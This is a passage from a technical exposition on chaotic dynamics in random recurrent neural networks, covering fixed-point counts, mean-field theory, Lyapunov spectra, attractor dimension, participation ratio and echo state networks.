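Chaos near the onset is therefore weak and very slow. At $g = 1.1$, a unit's activation becomes unrelated to its earlier value after a few multiples of 17 time units, whereas a small difference between two copies of the network takes 200 time units to grow by a factor of $e$. With the 10-millisecond neuronal time constant that Rajan and colleagues use, 17 and 200 time units are about 0.17 and 2 seconds. For strong coupling, the Lyapunov exponent grows much more slowly with $g$, roughly as $\ln g$.

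These results hold exactly only for an infinite network. In a finite one, the transition is spread over a range of $g$ of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 units. In *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, Pazó (2024) simulated a network of this size whose silent state lost stability at $g = 1.006$. As he lowered $g$ towards this value, chaos gave way to periodic activity slightly above it, and the network then fell silent.

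### Too many fixed points

Someone who applied Sussillo and Barak's search to one of these networks would find fixed points, and would go on finding new ones. Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, estimated how many there are with the Kac-Rice formula. The formula adds up, over all of state space, the probability density that the velocity is zero, weighted by the size of the Jacobian's determinant so that each zero counts once. Below $g = 1$ the mean number of fixed points tends to 1, the silent state alone. Just above, they found that it grows as

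$$e^{N(g-1)^2}.$$

For 10,000 units at $g = 1.1$ this is about $10^{43}$, and most of them are saddles.

The growth rate in this formula is probably too large. Zhang and Huang report from later work that the rate grows as the cube of $g-1$ near onset. There is good reason to believe this, because Wainrib and Touboul evaluated the determinant as if every unit had zero activation, where the slope of tanh is 1. At actual fixed points the activations have a variance near $g-1$, which lowers the slopes enough to offset, to leading order, the amount by which $g$ exceeds 1. Either way, the number of fixed points grows exponentially with $N$.

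This makes the original method impractical, because a few hundred searches can sample only a tiny fraction of the saddles. Even a complete list would defeat the method's purpose, because a list of $10^{43}$ saddles is far longer than the list of weights it is supposed to explain. The saddles could still be informative as a collection, even if no single one is.

Wainrib and Touboul suggested that trajectories wander from the neighbourhood of one saddle to another, which makes the network's activity sensitive to small disturbances. In support, they noted that the rate at which saddles multiply and the largest Lyapunov exponent both grow as $(g-1)^2$. If the rate for saddles is cubic instead, the two no longer match. They also simulated a particle in a plane with randomly placed hills, and found that its Lyapunov exponent rose about linearly with the logarithm of the number of hills. But a network's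 state moves in thousands of dimensions and has room to avoid the saddles, whereas a particle in a plane has to pass close to the hills.

Later work located the saddles more precisely. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fixed points and the chaotic trajectory occupy separate shells in state space, at different distances from the silent state, although the trajectory passes close to the fixed points. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (Yang, La Camera and Mongillo, 2025) studies networks in which inhibition dominates and each unit's output is zero for negative activations and proportional to positive ones. Chaos begins in these networks when the standard deviation of the weights, suitably scaled, passes $\sqrt{2}$. At 2.5, every fixed point is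 a saddle, but fewer than 4 per cent of its directions are unstable. The saddles resemble one another much more than random states with the same statistics would, and they occupy a small region that contains the chaotic attractor. Yang and colleagues checked the theory by exhaustive search, which is feasible only up to about 200 units.

The positions of the fixed points therefore indicate roughly where the activity will be, but a further result limits their use. *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos* (Fournier, Pacco and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough to solve for both its chaotic activity and its fixed points, with units that interact through products of pairs of activations. The two calculations agree exactly when the network has a stable fixed point, but not when it is chaotic. In the chaotic case, the trajectory's mean squared speed stays above zero,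 and its average size or average activation differs from that of the most numerous fixed points. Exponentially many fixed points still share the trajectory's typical size. In the chaotic regime where the average activation is not zero, this is also exactly the size at which the number of fixed points averaged over all random draws of the connections grows with network size at the same rate as the number in a typical draw. Yet the most numerous fixed points of that size have a different average activation from the trajectory's. The ecological study *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026) still describes explaining this kind of chaos through fixed points as an open challenge.

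### Inputs, noise and the shape of the response

The threshold $g = 1$ applies to networks of tanh units that receive no input. Rajan and colleagues took a network of 1,000 units with $g = 1.5$ and gave every unit a sinusoidal input with the same amplitude and frequency but a random phase. Without input, the network was chaotic. An input of amplitude 0.04 at 4 hertz added a regular oscillation on top of the chaos. At amplitude 0.2, the chaos disappeared and each unit repeated its own pattern on every cycle.

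The input's effect on chaos depended on its frequency in a way Rajan and colleagues did not expect. An input of amplitude 0.2 suppressed chaos between 3 and 7 hertz but not at lower or higher frequencies, and at 20 hertz the amplitude had to reach 0.44 to suppress it. The network's own fluctuations are strongest at zero frequency, so their spectrum does not suggest that an input of a few hertz would suppress chaos best. The mean-field equation does predict this when it includes the input as a periodic force on the particle. Because real neurons also receive noise from elsewhere, Rajan and colleagues predicted that the variability of their responses would be lowest at a few hertz but not zero.

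The random phases also keep the spatial pattern of the input unrelated to the pattern of connections, which lets the theory treat the two separately, as the companion paper *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) explains. In *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, Takasu and Aoyagi (2023) found that if the input reaches less than a critical fraction of the units, the network stays chaotic even when the input is very strong. That fraction depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. Whether a network is chaotic therefore depends partly on its input, and an analysis of the undriven network can find a chaotic attractor that never appears while the network is in use.

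*Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2026) shows that time-varying noise separates two events that coincide in the original model, the loss of local stability and the onset of chaos. At coupling strengths between the two, a small difference between two copies of the network can grow at first, but the copies eventually converge if they receive the same noise. Noise also keeps the correlation time finite at the transition to chaos, where it would otherwise become infinite. If the random input is constant in time, the two events coincide again.

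The shape of the response function can change how the network becomes chaotic. Pazó replaced tanh with $\tanh x + a\tanh^3 x$, which has the same slope at zero but a different third derivative, $6a - 2$. When the third derivative is negative, as for tanh, the slope is greatest at zero and chaos grows smoothly from zero. When $a$ exceeds 1/3, the slope at first increases away from zero, and chaos appears abruptly, with a Lyapunov exponent already above zero. At $a = 1$ this happens at $g = 0.866$, well below $g = 1$, where silence loses stability. Between these two values of $g$, the same network can be either silent or chaotic, depending on where it starts. To show this, Pazó took a chaotic network of 4,000 units at $g = 0.92$ and shrank all its activations towards their mean by a common factor. The network returned to chaos if the factor was just above a critical value, but its activity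 died out if the factor was just below it.

Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015) showed in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* that when neurons' responses rise sharply at a threshold, the transition to chaos disappears in the limit of a large network. Such a network fluctuates chaotically even at small coupling strengths.

### Does the noise carry news?

Mean-field theory describes the input to a unit as noise. *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) showed that the response function determines whether this noise brings something new at every moment or the unit's past can determine its future.

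If the power spectrum of a unit's activation falls exponentially or faster at high frequencies, the activation is so smooth that its exact past determines its entire future, much as a short piece of a sine wave determines the rest. The error function, an S-shaped curve that looks almost the same as tanh, produces such a spectrum. With tanh, the spectrum falls slightly more slowly, and new randomness keeps entering the activation. Blurring tanh with a Gaussian, however narrow, makes the future predictable again, but how far ahead forecasts are useful shrinks towards zero as the Gaussian narrows.

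This is consistent with the positive Lyapunov exponent. The exponent describes how the network evolves after a slight change in its whole state, while the result of Yadav and colleagues concerns how one unit's exact record continues. For a real record with limited resolution, they break the recent signal into independent components built from its successive time derivatives. Forecasts reach further as they resolve more components, but only logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of components extends the forecast by the same amount of time. They also forecast a unit in a finite network from its own past and the theoretical autocorrelation, without access to the connections or the other units.

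### Does the typical network explain this one?

A particular random network with 25 million weights fluctuates irregularly, with a certain correlation time. Mean-field theory doesn't use the values of the individual weights, but one can argue as follows that it still explains why this network fluctuates as it does.

1. In a large network, quantities such as the autocorrelation and the largest Lyapunov exponent have nearly the same values for almost every draw of the weights.
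2. The derivation shows which details of the weights do not affect these values.
3. To explain why a system has a property, it is enough to derive the property from some of the system's features and to show that its other details make no difference.
4. This network is one of the draws, so the theory explains why it has these properties.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended a version of the third, philosophical premise in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a model in which particles hop between the points of a grid by simple rules, yet reproduce the flow of real fluids. They argue that the model explains the flow because physicists can show that the differences between real molecules and hopping particles have no effect on it. Ross's argument about dynamical neuroscience, described above, has the same structure, but its evidence came from a single trained network.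 Here the derivation itself shows that other details of the weights have no effect, because it uses only their mean, variance and independence.

The first premise holds up well for the autocorrelation, as the simulations with 5,000 units show. It is less secure for other quantities, such as the number of fixed points. An average over all draws is not always the value for a typical draw, because a few unusual networks can dominate the average. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Le Doussal and Ros (2026), in *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems*, calculated both the average and the typical number of fixed points for a general class of random systems. The two grow at the same rate only if the interactions are fully non-reciprocal, meaning that the effect of one variable on another is unrelated to the effect in the other direction. According to their formulas,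 a system of 1,000 variables that is halfway to full reciprocity and has twice the critical amount of disorder has on average about $10^{10}$ times as many fixed points as a typical one. Yang and colleagues also found a small gap in networks with independent weights. The average count is therefore a poor guide to any given network, even where it correctly marks the transition.

Evidence for the second premise comes from networks quite unlike the 1988 model. Kadmon and Sompolinsky studied sparse networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, and found that replacing the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance changed neither the networks' behaviour nor the way chaos set in. *Consequences of Dale's law on the stability-complexity relationship of random neural networks* (2019) finds that when each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, fixed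 points begin to multiply exactly where mean-field theory places the transition. Some details do matter, such as the third derivative of the response function and correlations between the weights $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$. If these correlations are negative, the exponential growth rate of the number of fixed points rises linearly with distance from the transition, according to *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025), so the fixed points multiply much faster just beyond it. These exceptions do not damage the argument, because the same methods identify which details matter.

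One objection is that the theory does not predict any particular trajectory. It gives the variance of unit 17 but not what unit 17 will do next. Part of the reply is that even a simulation with every weight in place cannot forecast a chaotic trajectory for long. Yadav and colleagues also use the mean-field autocorrelation to forecast the activity of an individual unit, but they do this by extrapolating its record, which does not show which connections drove unit 17 upwards. Answering that question requires the weights and a different explanation. The theory does account for the features that all the trajectories share. It also predicts, without a new search, what will happen if the strength of all the weights changes, which the two variables of the averaging network failed to do.

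A more serious objection is that the theory explains no function. The random network computes nothing, and the theory treats all its units alike. A readout has to weight them differently, and the weights that work for one random network are useless for another with the same $g$. The theory can help explain what random networks are good for. Kadmon and Sompolinsky note that the slow fluctuations just above the transition suit tasks that last for seconds, and the results of Rajan and colleagues show when a network will respond reliably to a stimulus despite its own chaos. But these are capacities of the whole class. How a given network turns a given input into the right output depends on the details that the theory averages over.

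The hardest objection to the theory is that training breaks its assumption of independent weights. The derivation needs this independence so that the effects of a unit's activity that return to it through the network cancel out, but learning adjusts each weight in response to the activity. Theorists can include some of this dependence. If reciprocal weights are correlated, the returning effects no longer cancel, and in the model of Fournier and colleagues the equation for the typical unit gains a term that depends on the unit's own past. They also note that in this model the mean-field equations can follow a network while a learning rule changes its weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic extended the theory to networks whose weights are random plus a small structured part.

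Each of these replies replaces the class of networks with a new one, such as all networks produced by applying a certain learning rule to random starting weights. The first two premises then have to be established again for the new class, and the quantities that matter will include the task. This is feasible when the rule and the task are simple enough to write into the equations. For a network with a long and complicated training history, nobody yet knows how to specify a class in which it would be typical.

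## Counting the dimensions of chaotic activity

Mean-field theory describes one typical unit, but whether a low-dimensional explanation can work for a network depends on the joint activity of all its units, particularly how many dimensions that activity fills. Researchers count the dimensions of chaotic activity in two main ways, using either the network's Lyapunov exponents or the variances from principal component analysis. The two counts can differ widely for the same network.

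### One exponent for each direction

The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$, is the rate at which almost any small displacement eventually grows. To define the others, imagine a tiny ball of states around the network's current state. Suppose the network moves in steps of length $\delta$, and let $M(n)$ be the matrix that carries a small displacement through step $n$. For the rate network this is

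$$M(n) = (1-\delta)\,I + \delta\,J\,D(n),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D(n)$ holds the slope of tanh for each unit at that step. Over $m$ steps, the product $M(m)\cdots M(1)$ turns the ball into an ellipsoid. The lengths of its axes, relative to the radius of the ball, are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_N$ of the product, and the exponents are their long-run growth rates:

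$$\lambda_i = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m\delta}\ln\sigma_i(m).$$

The full list of Lyapunov exponents is called the Lyapunov spectrum. A theorem that Valery Oseledets published in 1968 guarantees, under mild conditions, that the limits defining these exponents exist and are the same for all typical trajectories on an attractor.

The sum of the first $k$ exponents is the growth rate of $k$-dimensional volumes. In the continuous-time rate network, all $N$ exponents sum to exactly $-N$, as Wang and Dai (2026) note in *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*. No unit connects to itself, so only the leak contributes to the total. The coupling strength $g$ therefore changes how growth and decay are distributed across directions, but not their sum. In a network of 100 units, a small volume of states shrinks by a factor of about $10^{43}$ per unit of time, even when the network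 is chaotic.

Multiplying the matrices on a computer and reading off the singular values does not work. If the largest exponent is 0.1 and the smallest is −2.1, the longest axis of the ellipsoid exceeds the shortest by a factor of $10^{16}$ after only 17 time units, and standard arithmetic cannot hold both. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, use the usual remedy:

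1. Let the network run until it has reached its attractor, then attach to its state a set of vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another.
2. Move the vectors forward with the Jacobians for a short time. They stretch, shrink and start to lean towards the fastest-growing direction.
3. Restore the right angles with a QR decomposition, which also yields each vector's stretch once the part that leans on the earlier vectors is gone.
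4. Repeat, and average the logarithms of the stretches over time.

The first vector gives $\lambda_1$. The first two span an area that grows at the rate $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, so the second gives $\lambda_2$, and each later vector gives the next exponent in the same way. Engelken and colleagues restored the right angles between the vectors once per time unit. When they waited much longer, rounding errors flattened the lower end of the spectrum.

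### Attractor dimension and entropy rate

In a chaotic system that loses volume overall, lengths in some directions grow while volumes in the full space shrink. James Kaplan and James Yorke proposed to estimate the dimension of the attractor as the dimension at which growth and shrinkage balance. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j$ is not negative. The Kaplan-Yorke dimension is

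$$D_{KY} = j + \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

The Lorenz system, a model of convection with three variables, is the standard example:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponents are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. They add up to −13.66, which matches the constant rate at which the equations shrink volumes, $10+1+\tfrac83$. The first two exponents sum to a positive number and all three to a negative one, so $j=2$ and $D_{KY} = 2 + 0.906/14.57 \approx 2.06$. The attractor's dimension is slightly higher than a surface's because the trajectory repeatedly folds into thin layers.

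Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that this number equals the information dimension, which measures how an attractor fills space at finer and finer resolution. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture only in special cases. For large networks, the Kaplan-Yorke dimension is the only practical option, because the data needed to estimate a dimension directly from recorded states grows exponentially with the dimension. Below, "attractor dimension" means the Kaplan-Yorke dimension.

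The positive exponents also measure how fast chaos reveals information about a system's starting state. Two states that an observer cannot tell apart now will drift apart until the observer can, and the entropy rate is the speed at which this reveals information. The sum of the positive exponents is an upper bound on the entropy rate, and under suitable conditions the two are equal. The Lorenz system has an entropy rate of 0.906 natural units, or about 1.3 bits, per unit of time. Engelken and colleagues point out that chaos in a neural network can bring out a signal encoded in the fine details of the starting state, but it amplifies noise if those details are noise.

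### Counting linear directions

The participation ratio starts from the variances $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ of the activity along its principal components:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}.$$

The ratio is $K$ if $K$ components share the variance equally, and 1 if one component has all the variance. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2. The ratio is a graded count of dimensions, so it doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off such as "the components that explain 95 per cent of the variance".

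The participation ratio can be much larger than the attractor dimension, even for a closed loop. Suppose an angle $\theta$ increases at constant speed, and 100 units have the activities $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos 50\theta$ and $\sin 50\theta$. The activities have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100. But $\theta$ alone specifies the state, which traces a closed curve. If the loop attracts nearby states, its largest Lyapunov exponent is zero and the rest are negative, so the attractor dimension is 1.

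The participation ratio can also underestimate the attractor dimension. Multiplying every value of $z$ in the Lorenz system by 1,000 puts almost all the variance along one axis, so the participation ratio falls nearly to 1, but the attractor dimension is still 2.06. A smooth, reversible change of variables preserves the Lyapunov exponents but can change the participation ratio. The firing rates and activations of a network therefore have the same attractor dimension, even if their participation ratios differ.

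The attractor dimension is the number of values needed to specify the state. The participation ratio, a more practical measure, is roughly the number of straight axes needed to plot the activity.

### Chaos that grows with the network

Engelken and colleagues computed full Lyapunov spectra for the random tanh network. When they plotted each exponent against its rank divided by $N$, the curves for networks of different sizes coincided. The attractor dimension and the entropy rate therefore grew in proportion to $N$, which the simulations confirmed over two orders of magnitude in network size. Physicists call this extensive chaos and expect it in systems made of many weakly interacting parts, such as a large volume of fluid, where a bigger system contains more parts. A network in which every unit connects to every other has no such parts, so the result could not be assumed, although Sompolinsky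 and colleagues had already argued for it in 1988.

The attractor dimension, as a fraction of $N$, rises with the coupling strength $g$, peaks at less than 10 per cent and then declines slightly. The largest Lyapunov exponent keeps rising, so beyond the peak a network becomes more sensitive to small disturbances while its activity occupies fewer dimensions. The dimension probably declines because strong coupling saturates most units, so a displacement in most directions decays at the rate of the leak.

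The instability is spread across the whole network. Engelken and colleagues computed the participation ratio of the units' contributions to the fastest-growing direction and got about $N/3$, the value for a direction with random Gaussian entries. In the networks of Torre and colleagues, silencing a few units stopped the transitions, but a random network has no small group of units with that effect.

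Entropy and dimension can also change in opposite directions. Long short-term memory (LSTM) units have gates that control how much each unit retains from one step to the next. In random networks of 200 such units, increasing retention lowered the entropy rate but raised the attractor dimension. Many exponents moved close to zero, so more of them had to be added before the sum turned negative.

Input lowered both measures. Engelken and colleagues gave each unit of the tanh network its own random, rapidly varying input and compared trajectories that started from different states under the same input. Stronger input pushed the exponents towards −1, partly by saturating more units and partly by disrupting the correlation between successive Jacobians. When the input was strong enough to make $\lambda_1$ negative, the trajectories from all starting states converged to a single one. For a given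 input, the attractor then has dimension zero, even though the activity over time may still spread over many principal components. The input causes this spread, and an analyst with only the recorded activity could easily mistake it for chaos.

These figures apply to continuous-time networks. Larger time steps sharply raised both the entropy rate and the attractor dimension, so the 10 per cent limit does not hold for networks that update in discrete steps, as most networks in machine learning do.

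### The participation ratio from theory

Finding the participation ratio from theory requires the covariances between pairs of units, which ordinary mean-field theory sets to zero. Each covariance is only of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but there are about $N^2$ of them, so the sum of their squares is of the same order as the contribution from the $N$ variances. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2023) calculates this sum by adding two units to a large network and working out how their activities become correlated. They do so because the two units receive input from the same sources, may be directly connected, and affect each other through the rest of the network. Requiring the added pair to behave like any other pair gives a closed set of equations.

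Like the attractor dimension, the participation ratio is extensive. At strong coupling it saturates at 12.6 per cent of $N$ for the firing rates and 6.02 per cent for the activations, because tanh bends the activity into additional directions. Near the onset of chaos, the variance of a unit is about $g-1$ and the contribution of the covariances is about $4.27/(g-1)$. Both participation ratios are then approximately

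$$PR \approx \frac{(g-1)^2}{(g-1)^2 + 4.27/(g-1)}\,N \approx \frac{(g-1)^3}{4.27}\,N.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $g = 1.1$ this gives 2.3 dimensions. The silent state of the same network has about 160 unstable directions, so counting them would badly overestimate the dimension of the activity. Clark and colleagues found in simulations that the most unstable of these directions carry far more of the variance than the others.

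The attractor dimension near the onset is similarly small. Engelken and colleagues found that the spectrum there is close to a semicircle from $-2-\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1$. Adding up the exponents from the largest down until their sum reaches zero, with $\lambda_1 \approx (g-1)^2/2$, gives an attractor dimension of about $0.46\,(g-1)^3 N$. The factor 0.46 is rough because the exact density of exponents near the upper edge is still an open question.

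| Network of 10,000 units | $g = 1.1$ | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, activations | 2.3 | about 600 |
| Participation ratio, firing rates | 2.3 | about 1,260 |
| Attractor dimension | roughly 5 | below 1,000 |

The formulas assume an infinite network, so the column for $g = 1.1$ may not apply to finite ones. Engelken and colleagues estimated the coupling at which chaos begins in 100 random networks of each size. At $N = 10{,}000$ the median was about 1.1, so roughly half of such networks would not be chaotic at this coupling.

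Clark and colleagues also found that the network as a whole changes more slowly than its units. Near the onset of chaos, a single unit's activity stays correlated with its own past for a time proportional to $1/(g-1)$, while correlations across the network persist for a time proportional to $1/(g-1)^2$. In simulations, the leading principal components were the slowest, with time scales many times longer than those of individual units. A plot of a random network's first few components therefore shows slow, smooth paths much like those that analysts look for in trained networks, even though the random network performs no task.

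### The full spectrum

The 1988 paper left open the "evaluation of the whole distribution of Lyapunov exponents", a problem Clark solved in October 2026. To count the exponents below a chosen value $s$, he multiplies every Jacobian by $e^{-\delta s}$. This lowers every exponent by $s$, so directions with exponents below $s$ now decay and the rest grow. He then counts the decaying directions.

To do this, Clark adds a kick to the displacement at one moment and looks for the response that stays finite in both the distant past and the distant future. In a single direction where the displacement halves at every step, the finite response to a kick of size 1 is zero before the kick, then 1, ½, ¼ and so on. In a direction where the displacement doubles at every step, a response that began with the same kick would grow forever, so the only finite response comes before the kick. Its last values are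 −¼ and −½, and the kick cancels it exactly, because $2 \times (-\tfrac12) + 1 = 0$. Just after the kick, the response is 1 in the decaying direction and 0 in the growing one. Adding up these responses over all directions gives the exact number of decaying directions, for a network of any size.

Clark adds one unit to a large network and works out how the others respond to it and act back on it. Their effect on the new unit's displacement reduces to two functions of the time lag, which he determines by requiring that the new unit be typical. The calculation depends on the whole history of the slope of tanh at that unit, whereas the largest exponent depends only on the correlation between the slopes at two times. It also requires a small extra term to single out the finite response. Clark takes the network size to infinity before removing this term, and he assumes that the order of the two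 limits does not matter. The theory closely matched simulated spectra of networks of 4,096 units at $g=3$ and $g=5$ with four different time steps, which supports this assumption. The results also confirm that, in continuous time, the attractor dimension stays below about a tenth of $N$.

AI models did much of the work. Clark had thought the problem intractable, but he asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to derive the spectrum in a session where it had already derived other results about random networks. After 100 minutes it had a solution that matched large simulations. This solution relied on a theorem about determinants of infinite-dimensional operators, and Clark found it hard to see why it worked. He then developed the more transparent argument with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also wrote all the code.

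Wang and Dai worked out the spectrum with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol at about the same time, by a route close to that first version. At $g = 2.5$, their attractor dimension, entropy rate and fraction of positive exponents agreed with simulations to within 3 per cent. Their largest exponent at $g = 1.2$ is 0.0119, whereas the near-onset formula $(g-1)^2/2$ gives 0.02, so that formula is accurate only very close to the transition.

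Their most informative experiment tests whether the timing of the Jacobians matters. They took the history of slopes from mean-field theory at $g = 1.3$ and played it back three times as fast through the same kind of random weights. The Jacobian at any one moment had the same statistics as before, and the exponents still summed to $-N$, but in systems of 4,096 units the average number of positive exponents fell from 10 to 2.5. Local linear approximations, such as those from fixed-point analysis, therefore cannot determine the number of unstable directions unless they include how long the network spends near each point.

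### Is a tenth of N low?

The random network's attractor has less than a tenth of the possible dimensions, so the units do not move independently. This dependence is hard to see from pairs of units alone, because their activity is almost uncorrelated.

For an explanation like the one Sussillo and Barak gave of their averaging network, the absolute number of dimensions matters more than the fraction. That network needed two dimensions. A strongly coupled random network of 10,000 units may need nearly a thousand, and doubling its size doubles that number, whereas a ring attractor has one dimension however many units form it. Even near the onset of chaos, where the fraction is tiny, the number becomes large as the network grows. At $g = 1.1$, the rough formula above gives 5 dimensions for 10,000 units but about 460 for a million. A description by a few coordinates fails because the dimension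 grows with the network, and it would fail even if the fraction were a hundredth.

Knowing that an attractor has 900 dimensions does not reveal which 900 functions of the activations would serve as its coordinates, and these functions would probably be nonlinear. Even if we knew them, a model with 900 interacting variables would be smaller than the original network but not much easier to understand.

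### Spectra of trained networks

Training can remove nearly all of these dimensions. Engelken and colleagues used FORCE learning, which keeps the output error small from the first step, to train a chaotic network of 200 units with $g = 1.5$ to produce a sine wave. Afterwards the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero and the activity followed a closed orbit, so the attractor dimension was 1 and the entropy rate was zero. The individual units had waveforms quite different from the sine wave they produced together.

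The Lyapunov spectrum can also distinguish networks that perform the same task. In a harder task, networks of 500 units responded to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. Engelken and colleagues trained them with FORCE, full-FORCE and backpropagation through time. Full-FORCE adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each unit matches a teacher network, while backpropagation through time unrolls the network over its time steps and follows the gradient of the error. Full-FORCE produced the most negative largest exponent, so its networks recovered fastest from tiny disturbances. The exponents don't measure recovery from larger disturbances. Trained networks often have several attractors, and a big enough push can move the state from one to another even if every exponent is negative.

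Backpropagation through time multiplies the same Jacobians that define the Lyapunov exponents. A strongly positive exponent makes the error signal explode as it travels back through time, and strongly negative ones make it vanish. A network that must learn from events many steps in the past should therefore have some exponents near zero. Engelken later based a training method on this idea, and Clark reports that pushing the exponents towards zero during training helps networks learn long time dependencies.

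Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, looked for such a relation in LSTM networks that process real data. The exponents are well defined here because every input sequence yields the same spectrum if the inputs come from a source with stable statistics. They trained networks of 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using 60 combinations of learning rate and dropout (the random silencing of units during training). The networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero made better predictions. When networks of 256 units were trained to predict human movement from motion-capture data, those with a higher mean of all the exponents did better. Vogt and colleagues had expected this difference, because predicting text depends on carrying a little information over many steps, while predicting movement depends on relations among many simultaneous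 signals. They did not test whether the exponents cause the better performance.

The spectrum took most of its final shape within the first few passes through the data, although the largest exponent settled more slowly. Computing it took about 4 per cent of the training time, so Vogt and colleagues suggested using it to identify promising networks early. *Hyperpruning* (2025) applies a version of this idea to pruned networks, which are networks with many connections removed. The method trains each candidate briefly and compares its spectrum with that of the full network. It then discards some candidates, generates new ones, and trains only the survivors at length. This can work as long as the spectrum predicts accuracy, even if nobody knows which directions the exponents belong to or what the network does with them.

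## Reservoir computing and computation by passing states

The random networks described so far perform no task, but a readout can still use their activity. In reservoir computing, the designer connects the units at random, keeps those connections fixed, and trains only the readout. Herbert Jaeger introduced the method in 2001 as the echo state network, which uses rate units. Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram independently developed much the same idea in 2002 as the liquid state machine, which uses spiking neurons. Its name comes from an analogy with a pond, whose ripples depend on which stones fell in and when. An observer could in principle work out the recent past from the present surface.

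To train a reservoir, one runs it on example inputs, stores its states as the rows of a matrix $X$, and looks for readout weights $w$ that bring $Xw$ close to the target output $y$. Linear regression gives them in one step:

$$w = (X^\top X + \beta I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $\beta$ is a small positive number that keeps the weights from growing large. No error signal travels back through time, so exploding and vanishing gradients do not arise.

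### Reading the past from the present

Two linear units are enough to show how a readout can recover an earlier input. Both receive the same input $u(t)$, but one keeps half of its last activation and the other keeps half with the sign reversed:

$$x_1(t) = \tfrac12 x_1(t-1) + u(t), \qquad x_2(t) = -\tfrac12 x_2(t-1) + u(t).$$

If the network starts at zero and receives 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the activations end at 0.325 and −0.325. The readout's task is to report the previous input, 0.6, which neither unit shows. When one activation is subtracted from the other, all inputs from an even number of steps ago cancel:

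$$x_1(t) - x_2(t) = u(t-1) + \tfrac14 u(t-3) + \tfrac1{16}u(t-5) + \dots$$

Here the difference is 0.65. Regression on a long random input would yield weights of 15/16 and −15/16, which give 0.61. If the inputs are independent, this readout accounts for 94 per cent of the variance of the previous input. A readout that adds the activations recovers the current input equally well, but the best readout for the input two steps back accounts for only 6 per cent of its variance.

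Adding these fractions over all delays gives exactly 2. Jaeger proved that for independent inputs and a linear readout the total cannot exceed the number of units, so a reservoir has limited memory to divide among past inputs. Linear units can supply only weighted sums of those inputs. Units with a nonlinear response function such as tanh, shifted off centre by a constant input, also supply products of past inputs. A linear readout needs these products to determine, for example, whether the last two inputs had the same sign.

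### Forgetting the start

The regression is useful only if the state depends on the input and not on where the network started. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines *echo states* as states that the input history determines uniquely. One can test for them by starting two copies of a network in different states, feeding both the same input, and checking that the copies converge. In the two-unit example, any difference between the copies halves at every step.

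In an echo state network with the update rule $x(t) = \tanh(Wx(t-1) + Bu(t))$, two copies of the network that receive the same input will converge, whatever that input is, if the largest singular value of $W$ is below 1. This is because tanh never enlarges a difference, so each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most that singular value. In a large random network with weight variance $g^2/N$, the largest singular value is about $2g$, so this condition guarantees convergence only for $g < \tfrac12$. Above that value the copies can still converge, even beyond $g = 1$ if the input is strong enough to suppress the chaos.

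A related condition is fading memory, which *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) informally describes as an exponentially diminishing influence of older inputs on the present state. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, proved that echo state networks with a linear readout can approximate any rule with fading memory and bounded inputs arbitrarily closely over unlimited time. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for each rule, but not that a random network of a given size will work. It also doesn't cover rules that need unlimited memory, such as reporting whether the number of pulses so far is odd.

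A network can gain such memory if its trained outputs feed back into it. In *A Neurodynamical Model for Working Memory*, Pascanu and Jaeger trained an echo state network to track the nesting depth of brackets in a noisy stream of graphical script. They interpret its memory states, at least intuitively, as attractors of an input-driven system.

### Memory in transit

Neither the two-unit network nor a larger reservoir without feedback holds a past input in a resting state. The readout catches the information while the state is on its way somewhere else, which theorists call transient computation. Such a network need not be random. The clearest case is a chain of $N$ units in which each unit excites only the next:

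$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + u(t), \qquad \frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + x_{k-1}.$$

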